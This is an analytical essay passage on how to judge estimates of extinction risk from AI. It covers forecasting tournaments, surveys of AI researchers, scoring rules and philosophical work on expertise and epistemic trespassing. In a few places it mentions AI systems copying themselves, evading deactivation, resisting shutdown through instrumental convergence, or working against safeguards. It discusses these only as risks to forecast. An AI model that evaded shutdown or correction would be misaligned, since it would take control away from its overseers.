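| Compounding a repeated risk | Fully | The arithmetic is the same, though nobody has a reliable figure to put into it |
| Estimating risk from near misses | Partly | Incidents reveal weak points, but the record is short and the models keep changing |
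| Normal accident theory | Partly | AI developers also run complex, fast systems, but an AI system might work against its safeguards |
| Material accounting | Partly | Inspectors can count chips, but not copies of weights or software |
| Satellite monitoring | Partly | Satellites can find large data centres but cannot see what the chips are doing |
| A treaty that trades restraint for benefits | Partly | Countries could share useful AI, but the same models may be dangerous |
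| A worst-case calculation like the one for the atmosphere | Not at all | No known law limits what a more capable system could do |
| Second-strike deterrence | Not at all | A state that relies on sabotage has to attack before its rival succeeds |

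## How well experts judge risks outside their own field

In the mid-1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for forecasts that he could later check. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected tens of thousands of probabilities from them over almost two decades. Most questions were about whether something, such as economic growth, would increase, decrease or stay roughly the same. The experts answered questions about regions inside and outside their specialism, so Tetlock could compare their accuracy on each.

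In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that specialists were hardly better at forecasting their own subject than experts from other fields. Both groups did better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, but simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, were more accurate than all three groups. Experts who explained most events by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many smaller ones, and they did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality.

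If the same is true of AI, a well-read outsider may forecast it about as well as an AI researcher, though neither may do it well. But Tetlock tested predictions about politics and economics, and making such predictions is only part of what experts do. Alan Robock's estimate of how far soot would cool the Earth, for example, comes from a physical model, and a political scientist could not match it by reading the news.

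### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock later ran tournaments on short-range questions, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. Some people were consistently accurate over a year or two, and he called them superforecasters. In 2022 he and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 of them and 80 experts to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and other causes.

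Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the tournament's four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from every field mixed together. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the fourth, the teams looked at each other's forecasts. At every stage, participants could revise their forecasts and had to explain them.

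Paying people for accurate forecasts is difficult when the question is whether humans will be extinct by 2100. Rose Hadshar, in an account of the AI forecasts that she wrote with the institute, explains that the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others' forecasts best earned the highest scores. The institute also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

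Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, and those who do this well may or may not be good at predicting the future. If everyone shares the same mistake, the person who expects it scores best. In the tournament, participants with high scores gave lower estimates of extinction. The top-scoring fifth of AI specialists, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI specialists. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, which might explain their advantage.

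The experts were an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that, according to the full report, about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a grave danger. The readers also noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. AI researchers who think extinction is a silly subject were probably less likely to sign up for months of debate about it, and perhaps less likely to stay.

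### What each group predicted

The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe, which gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

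| Cause | Group | People | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear specialists | 13 | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists in other fields | 44–45 | 8% | 0.19% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists in existential risk generally | 14–15 | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10% |
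| Nuclear weapons | College graduates, surveyed separately | 478 | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI specialists | 29–30 | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. This fits climate and crop models in which nuclear war could kill billions and still leave many survivors.

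Specialists in other fields agreed with the nuclear specialists about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but their estimate of the chance of extinction was about a third of the nuclear specialists' estimate. The difference probably comes more from disagreement about nuclear winter than about the likelihood of war. Some participants thought even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. One team also noted that many nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether the campaigning had shaped the research or resulted from it.

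Participants also disagreed about how to count past events. The most common base rate for a nuclear catastrophe was zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10 percent of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. Participants with higher forecasts usually gave more weight to near misses, as Martin Hellman does. One team found that the choice of base rate alone could change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

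The tournament included only 13 nuclear specialists, so it is a poor guide to what the nuclear field thinks, even about nuclear war, and a worse one to how people like Robock or Angela Kane judge AI. But participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. A nuclear specialist who signs a statement on AI may therefore fear it because of a general sense that civilisation is fragile, which they might have had before they studied nuclear weapons. If an AI researcher's warning reflects the same outlook, the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than two independent judgments would be.

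A general tendency to worry does not explain everything, however. Specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent. They agreed in a case where geologists and astronomers can work out a rate from a long record of asteroid impacts.

Medians also hide huge disagreements. Among the superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Some superforecasters' estimates were closer to the typical AI specialist's than to other superforecasters' estimates.

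The institute's later study, *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, included many more nuclear specialists. In it, 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 1.83 percent chance to a nuclear catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people by 2050. Superforecasters thus gave the larger disaster the higher probability, although any war that killed 800 million people would also kill 10 million. Different people answered the two questions, and the dates differ by five years, so the estimates do not strictly contradict each other. But the extra five years are unlikely to explain the discrepancy, which suggests that even good forecasters' estimates of rare disasters can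 be wrong by a large factor.

### Why debate changed few minds

The organisers hoped that knowledge and forecasting skill would produce a shared estimate once the two groups talked, but *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, says they didn't. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite payments for persuasive arguments.

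One suggested explanation is that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when their forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about AI.

The format may have contributed. In comments on the institute's announcement, several participants said they had found the work exhausting. One described a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls to discuss assumptions properly and doubted that anyone could settle such complex questions in comment threads.

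The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether lack of time explained the disagreement. It had a smaller group of 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI discuss it in much more depth. The institute reported that the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and came to understand each other's arguments, but converged very little. Lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

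Both sides gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant areas. They also gave similar chances that AI would cause either extinction or a collapse in population and wellbeing within the next thousand years: 40 percent in the concerned group and 30 percent among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would arrive.

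The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the groups' estimates closer together. The best one they found would close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 25. The event that would alarm the concerned group most was a finding by an independent evaluator such as METR that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1 percent, if it happened. The Hugging Face incident does not qualify, because it did not show that the models could evade deactivation.

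### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Three of the four AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and the fourth was about gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

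| What AI achieved | Probability from AI specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. The questions are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. The results therefore favour the specialists by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios as if the questions were independent.

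The climate questions give another reason for caution. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and this time the specialists were further off. Specialists predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps specialists did better than superforecasters on AI and worse on carbon capture because they tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study.

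Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Tetlock had found much the same about political experts twenty years earlier. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though the median was still not clearly more accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

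Participants' accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction and other long-term risks. So nobody can yet use the scores to decide whether 3 percent or 0.38 percent is the better estimate for AI.

The scores are relevant to the first step of the usual argument for extinction, that AI will become far more capable than people. A forecaster who greatly underestimated how capable AI would be in 2025 has reason to expect capable systems sooner. We can roughly estimate how this correction would affect the total, because after the tournament the institute asked participants what they would think if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that would transform the world to a comparable degree.

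Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent on that assumption. The AI specialists' median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. Granting the first step therefore more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median, but the specialists' was still six times as high. The remaining gap must come from the later steps, such as whether people would lose control of the systems and whether anyone would survive. Scores on mathematics benchmarks provide almost no evidence about those steps.

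### What AI researchers tell surveys

Surveys reach many more AI researchers than the tournament did, but respondents put much less thought into each answer. In 2022 the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how good or bad the long-term effects of advanced AI would be. Only about 17 percent of those invited replied, and their median estimate was a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

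Such a low response rate can make a survey overstate concern if worried researchers reply more often than others. In a hypothetical example, 20 percent of all researchers are worried, and 30 percent of them reply, compared with 12 percent of the others. The overall response rate is about 16 percent, and worried researchers make up 38 percent of the replies, almost twice their true share. The survey could also understate concern if researchers who fear extinction are tired of answering surveys about it.

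Katja Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). About 15 percent of those invited replied, 2,778 people in all, and different respondents saw different wordings of the question. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, respondents gave a median answer of 5 percent. The median was 10 percent when the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. It was probably higher because naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

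The public's answers depend even more on wording. When the institute asked one group of college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median was 5 percent. When it asked another group for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the answer was about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that wording probably swayed specialists and superforecasters less, since most specialists had already considered the subject and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even if wording lowered their answers by a factor of only a thousand, a 3 percent estimate would become 0.003 percent. The tournament's briefing on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5 percent, which may have influenced participants who had no firm view.

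It is also unclear how much expertise AI researchers have on this question. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Studying the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and one survey is not enough to determine which.

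Experts chosen without regard to AI rank other risks above it. In 2025 the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people from universities, business, government and civil society about the worst risks of the next ten years. They ranked extreme weather first and harmful effects of AI fifth, and the Forum's discussion of AI mostly covered jobs and military misuse. The Forum did not ask them for a probability of extinction, so their ranking does not contradict the 5 percent estimate from AI researchers.

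No survey yet shows how the progress of 2026 has changed the views of AI researchers as a whole. The estimates that Evan Hubinger and other company staff gave that year are not a substitute for a survey of the field.

### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom because of a forecast owes them a justification that sceptics could accept. That justification could be a record of similar past events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for the paths of asteroids. They considered that forecasts of extinction from AI have neither, and so are personal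 judgments expressed as numbers.

They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at judging tiny probabilities, and the arithmetic supports them. A common way to score a forecast is to take the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the error adds on average

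(p − q)²

to the score, where lower is better. Saying 60 percent when the truth is 50 percent adds 0.01. Saying 3 percent when the truth is 0.38 percent adds only 0.0007, although the forecaster has overestimated the danger eightfold. A person could make the second kind of mistake on every question about a rare disaster and still rank among the best forecasters. Karger similarly acknowledges that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20 and 80 percent.

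Researchers could test whether people exaggerate small risks in general by asking them to forecast many unlikely events whose outcomes will soon be known. Out of 100 independent events that someone rates at 3 percent, about three should happen, but if the true chance of each is 0.38 percent, probably none will. The test would not show whether that person exaggerates the risk of human extinction from AI, because a forecaster can be well calibrated about bank failures and earthquakes and know nothing about how AI systems behave.

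Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle which group's forecast is better either. The AI specialists' median forecast implies a 97 percent chance that humanity will still exist then, and the superforecasters' implies a 99.62 percent chance. Survival would therefore shift the odds towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

Karger replies that policymakers make implicit forecasts anyway. When legislators decide whether to hold hearings on extinction from AI, they are judging whether the risk is large enough to deserve their time. Writing the numbers down lets others see where they disagree. This is a good reason to publish forecasts, but it doesn't make them accurate, and readers can give a precise figure more weight than it deserves. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating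 future biological catastrophes, while accepting that they may be wrong.

Some decisions also depend less on the exact risk estimate than the dispute suggests. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of the risk differed widely. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing efforts to reduce these threats. They may have put AI first in the other questions because they thought it was underfunded compared with nuclear risk.

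Narayanan and Kapoor would accept measures that do good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Better computer security and outside testing of models probably qualify, since they also protect people against ordinary crime and faulty products. A prohibition on superintelligence would give up large possible benefits, so whether it is justified depends on the size of the risk. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38 percent risk of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3 percent risk means 240 million, so either could justify great sacrifices. But if rewording the question lowered the superforecasters' estimate by the same factor as it lowered the public's, the expected deaths would fall from 30 million to about 30.

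## Who should speak on AI risk, and about what

In July 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the technology news site TechCrunch that Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees had both called AI a threat to human existence although neither worked in AI. He said that people who did knew how hard it was to get anything working well enough to sell. Brooks himself had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He had also explained on the radio, in WBUR's *We Hardly Understand Anything* (2016), why he thought Hawking and Elon Musk were wrong to fear robots.

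Brooks (2017) gave fuller reasons in an essay that September. He thinks that when people see a machine perform a task, they assume it has the general competence of a human who can do that task. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that people don't eat them. Image-labelling software of the time could produce the same caption without any of this knowledge. Someone who has seen only demonstrations is especially likely to overestimate a machine in this way.

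Brooks also objects to arguments that nobody can refute. In his example, a time traveller hands Isaac Newton an iPhone that glows, plays music and does sums. Newton would not know its limits, and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks debates about future AI are just as vague about its limits. People tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, which he writes "is not an argument."

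But Brooks blames insiders too. He thinks the worry about machines with the wrong values came from researchers who found an interesting problem and used their fame to call it urgent. He also writes that people in the field underestimate how long robots and AI take to reach wide use. If he is right, working in AI does not by itself make someone a reliable judge of its future.

Brooks's own essay is an example. He argued that self-improving AI was remote, partly because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Nine years later, AI systems write most of the code at the leading developers. Brooks did quote Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong, and he admitted that he should perhaps be wary of it himself.

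*Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) makes the same objection, noting that none of the prominent public figures who had issued dire warnings about AI, including Musk, Hawking and Henry Kissinger, was an AI expert. But people who warn about AI also use the objection against people who don't. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that when Zuckerberg called fearful people "pretty irresponsible", Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's complaint that Pinker, a psychologist, did not understand the difference between general AI and the narrow kind that drives a car. If a lack of expertise disqualifies people from speaking, it disqualifies both Hawking and Pinker, so the objection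 doesn't help us decide which of them was right.

### How a lay person can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone who knows little about a subject can decide which of two rival experts to believe, and he listed five kinds of evidence. The table applies them to Musk and to Alan Robock, a climate scientist who models nuclear winter. Both men have signed statements about AI.

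| Evidence | Robock | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and answers to critics | Detailed and published on nuclear winter | Mostly short public remarks |
| Agreement from other experts | Climate scientists disagree about soot, and AI researchers about extinction | AI researchers disagree about extinction |
| Credentials and ratings by other experts | Distinguished professor of climate science | None in AI research, though he employs people who have them |
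| Interests and biases | No AI product to sell | Owns a frontier developer |
| Track record | Forest fires have confirmed part of his theory, but he has no record on AI | Said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across America by the end of 2017, which did not happen |

Goldman thinks a lay listener who cannot follow every technical argument might still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. He admits that a polished speaker can give this impression without knowing more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this method fails in the disputes where people need it, because well-prepared debaters will beat real experts who are bad at debating.

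Counting the experts on each side is also harder than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Hearing from a thousand followers tells us nothing that we did not learn from the guru. In general, if X already supports a claim, Y's support multiplies the odds that it is true by

P(Y agrees, if the claim is true and X agrees) ÷ P(Y agrees, if the claim is false and X agrees)

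Suppose Geoffrey Hinton would sign a warning 60 percent of the time if it were correct and 20 percent if it were not. His signature multiplies the odds by 3. A colleague studies Hinton's reasons, looks for flaws and then signs 60 percent of the time if the warning is correct and 30 percent if it is not. The colleague adds a factor of 2, for a total of 6. A second colleague signs 80 percent of the time whenever Hinton does, whether or not the warning is correct. That adds a factor of 1, and a hundred people like him would still add nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

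Some signatories of the Center for AI Safety's sentence may likewise have relied on Hinton's name. Robock is probably more independent of Hinton than a Google engineer is, because he works in a different field. But his signature adds weight only if he is also less likely to sign a mistaken warning than a correct one, and he can't use his climate models to spot a mistake about how neural networks behave.

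Goldman also warns that a whole discipline can share a bias, which makes agreement within it misleading. Researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate their results. He cites a review of studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Only an astronomer can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. But nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of human extinction, and forecasters' accuracy on nearer events has so far not helped identify who is right about extinction.

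Levy's wider criticism is that people cannot apply Goldman's tests without much of the expertise they lack. Scientists have to rely on each other constantly, and only someone who knows a field can tell when that reliance has become groupthink. People who reject climate science accuse climate scientists of groupthink. Levy concludes that the tests mostly help people extend the trust they already have to new sources, so those who start by trusting the wrong people will usually keep doing so. This argument is convincing about judging experts' independence but less so about judging their interests, because a reader can find out that Musk owns an AI company without any training in machine learning.

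### When judging another field is trespassing

Linus Pauling, who signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold. Medical researchers tested the claim and found no such effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud. Vitamin manufacturers funded his vitamin C campaign and made fortunes.

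Pauling is the leading example in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), by the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Epistemic trespassers are experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence, the skills or both. He objects to their confident opinions, but not to people investigating subjects outside their field.

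Some questions belong to several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes geology, palaeontology, climatology and more. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and says that experts who answer them from one field alone are trespassing, often without noticing. Whether AI could kill everyone is a hybridized question, because it involves machine learning, computer security, biology, climate science and the behaviour of governments. Hinton and Robock therefore both trespass when they confidently answer the whole question.

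Ballantyne examines three defences that a trespasser might offer, and thinks few trespassers can use any of them.

A trespasser might defend speaking outside their field by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. This is a good defense if the other field is astrology, but people are too quick to say this about research they do not do themselves. Neither Robock nor Musk could say it about machine learning.

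A trespasser might instead claim that evidence from his own field settles the matter. Ballantyne doubts this for most live disputes, since experts probably wouldn't still be arguing if anyone had conclusive evidence. The claim is more plausible for a small part of the question. If Robock's models show that many people would survive even the largest nuclear war, that is strong evidence that today's nuclear weapons alone would not cause human extinction, whatever AI can do.

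Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over from one field to another. Psychologists have tested this for over a century. In one experiment, boys shot at a target under water, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the depth changed. But children in Brazil who could do sums while selling corn in the street failed at similar sums on paper. In another study, about three quarters of schoolchildren gave a number when researchers told them that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was.

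The boys succeeded because the two tasks had the same underlying structure and they knew the principle. Nuclear inspectors who turn to AI need a similar reason to expect success. They have one for counting chips, but not for counting copies of a model. Musk has built rockets and cars, and his skill at running large engineering projects probably helps him build data centres, but it gives him no special insight into whether a trained model will accept correction. People who know little about a subject also tend not to realise how little they know, so a founder's confidence is poor evidence of expertise.

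A trespasser who has no defence can learn the other field or make a narrower claim. Ballantyne counts conditional statements as part of an expert's own field, so Robock can say what would happen to harvests if an AI system started a nuclear war, without judging whether one could. He can also work with someone from the other field who checks his answer. Ballantyne compares this to a legal right of way across private land.

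In *Epistemic neighbors* (2022), Jamie Watson, an ethicist who advises hospitals, argues that Ballantyne counts too many people who speak outside their field as intruders. Watson describes a cancer specialist who recommends a bone marrow transplant. The patient's main doctor, a blood specialist, rejects the advice because the patient cannot get the adequate nutrition a transplant requires. The blood specialist is not an expert on cancer but understands enough about it to judge the advice, and knows more about the patient. Total outsiders sometimes help too. The company InnoCentive posted 21 problems that a drug maker's chemists could not solve, and people from outside solved just over a third of them.

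Watson thinks experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that their own competence covers part of it. By this standard, a computer security researcher can speak with authority on whether a model could break into a power station, but a climate scientist has little authority on loss of control, because the two subjects hardly overlap. InnoCentive's outsiders also had an advantage that signatories lack, because the chemists could test whether their proposed solutions worked.

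Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, agree that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers think, but add that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer. A nuclear scientist who has read only the most alarming AI researchers, or only the most dismissive, would not meet this condition.

The economics writer Noah Smith questions whether a field can belong to one group of experts. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), he asks why philosophers should own questions about religion when clergy and sociologists study it too, and says that experts are in practice communities of people who recognise each other as experts. The same dispute arises over extinction from AI, which machine learning researchers, philosophers and forecasters can all claim as their subject. Smith's point is a good reason to distrust titles,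 but a person who has spent years training large models still has evidence that others lack.

### Contributing to a field and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) began by asking whether governments should refer technical decisions to the widest democratic process or rely on the best expert advice. Their answer depends on separating two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise cannot, but have learned to discuss it competently with those who can.

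Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, without doing physics himself. In a 2006 test, he and a physicist answered the same questions in writing, and most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were his. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, says that scientists, like sociologists, can discuss work they don't do themselves. They need this ability because fields are so specialised. According to Watson, about a thousand physicists coordinate their work on gravitational waves, though most would need a long apprenticeship to take over a job in another part of the project.

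Formal qualifications are a poor guide to either kind of expertise. Collins and Evans re-examine Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, radioactive rain fell on the farmers' hills, and the government restricted sheep sales. Government scientists expected the problem to last weeks, partly because they had studied how caesium behaves in clay, whereas the hills are peaty. The farmers had no degrees in ecology, but they had contributory expertise because they knew the land and how sheep graze on it. The scientists made little use of this knowledge.

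Robock has contributory expertise on the effects of nuclear war. He could acquire interactional expertise in AI by spending a few years talking with people who build it, but a signature does not show whether he has. Musk has been talking to AI researchers since before he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, so he can probably discuss the subject competently, though he is not known for AI research. He does have contributory expertise in how a company behaves when a rival is about to overtake it, which most AI researchers know less about. His doubt that research will slow down deserves attention for that reason, although he is also one of the people who could slow it.

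Collins and Evans also separate expertise from political rights. A person can have a right to take part in a decision without specialist knowledge of it, and experts do not get extra votes for their knowledge. Looking back on the paper, Collins and Evans say their theory can be used against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

### The physicists who doubted and the astronomer who warned

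In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few eminent American physicists helped delay action on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Frederick Seitz, a well-known solid-state physicist and former head of the National Academy of Sciences, began helping the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research in 1979. In 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, to defend President Reagan's plan for missile defences. The institute later disputed the evidence on climate change.

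Oreskes and Conway found that these men did hardly any original research on the subjects they disputed. Journalists quoted them anyway, often as if scientists were evenly divided. Goldman's tests would have helped readers who knew that the men's credentials were in other subjects, that most specialists disagreed with them and that an industry was paying for some of the work, but few newspaper readers would have known any of this.

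Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb, so the comparison with nuclear scientists who now warn about AI is uncomfortable, because they too use prestige from one subject to speak on another. The main difference is that Seitz and his colleagues attacked conclusions that most researchers in the field had accepted, whereas AI researchers have no consensus on extinction, and a nuclear scientist who signs a warning sides with some of them. The comparison applies at least as well to eminent outsiders who assure the public that AI is harmless, since Seitz and his colleagues were also reassuring people.

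Carl Sagan's case is harder to judge. In October 1983 Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine. He and four colleagues did not publish the calculations in *Science* until December, though they had privately asked other scientists to review them. He then argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the superpowers should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter.

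Sagan was at most a neighbour, in Watson's sense, on the physics of nuclear winter. He had studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars, and his co-authors worked on particles in the atmosphere. He was a citizen with a relevant fact on the size of arsenals. Critics accused him of making political claims that his science did not yet support, and in 1986 two climate scientists calculated a much milder cooling. Later models have again predicted severe cooling, and the dispute continues. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus for him to act, so the early publicity may have done some good even if the first estimates were too high.

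Sagan made a clearer mistake in 1991, when he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Fred Singer, another of the physicists in *Merchants of Doubt*, said on television that rain would soon wash the smoke out. Singer was much closer to the truth, since little smoke reached the stratosphere, and Sagan later admitted his error in print. A reader who judged the two men by motive or reputation would probably have believed Sagan.

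### Three views about who should speak

Brooks's objection, taken strictly, means only AI researchers should speak about the danger. The best argument for this is that they have watched systems fail and know which demonstrations are misleading. In 2017 this rule would have excluded many of the most famous warnings, but it excludes far fewer now that prominent AI researchers such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are issuing them.

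AI researchers are also a self-selected group. Sameer Singh, who studies machine learning at the University of California, Irvine, said in 2017 that he and many of his colleagues were more positive than Musk, "otherwise we wouldn't be working in this area". *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg’s Artificial Intelligence Divide* (Burch, 2017) quotes him as an expert who disagrees with Musk, but the remark weakens his opinion as evidence. If people who expect disaster avoid the field, a survey of AI researchers will understate concern among people who understand AI. In April 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Knowledge and self-selection may each explain part of that difference.

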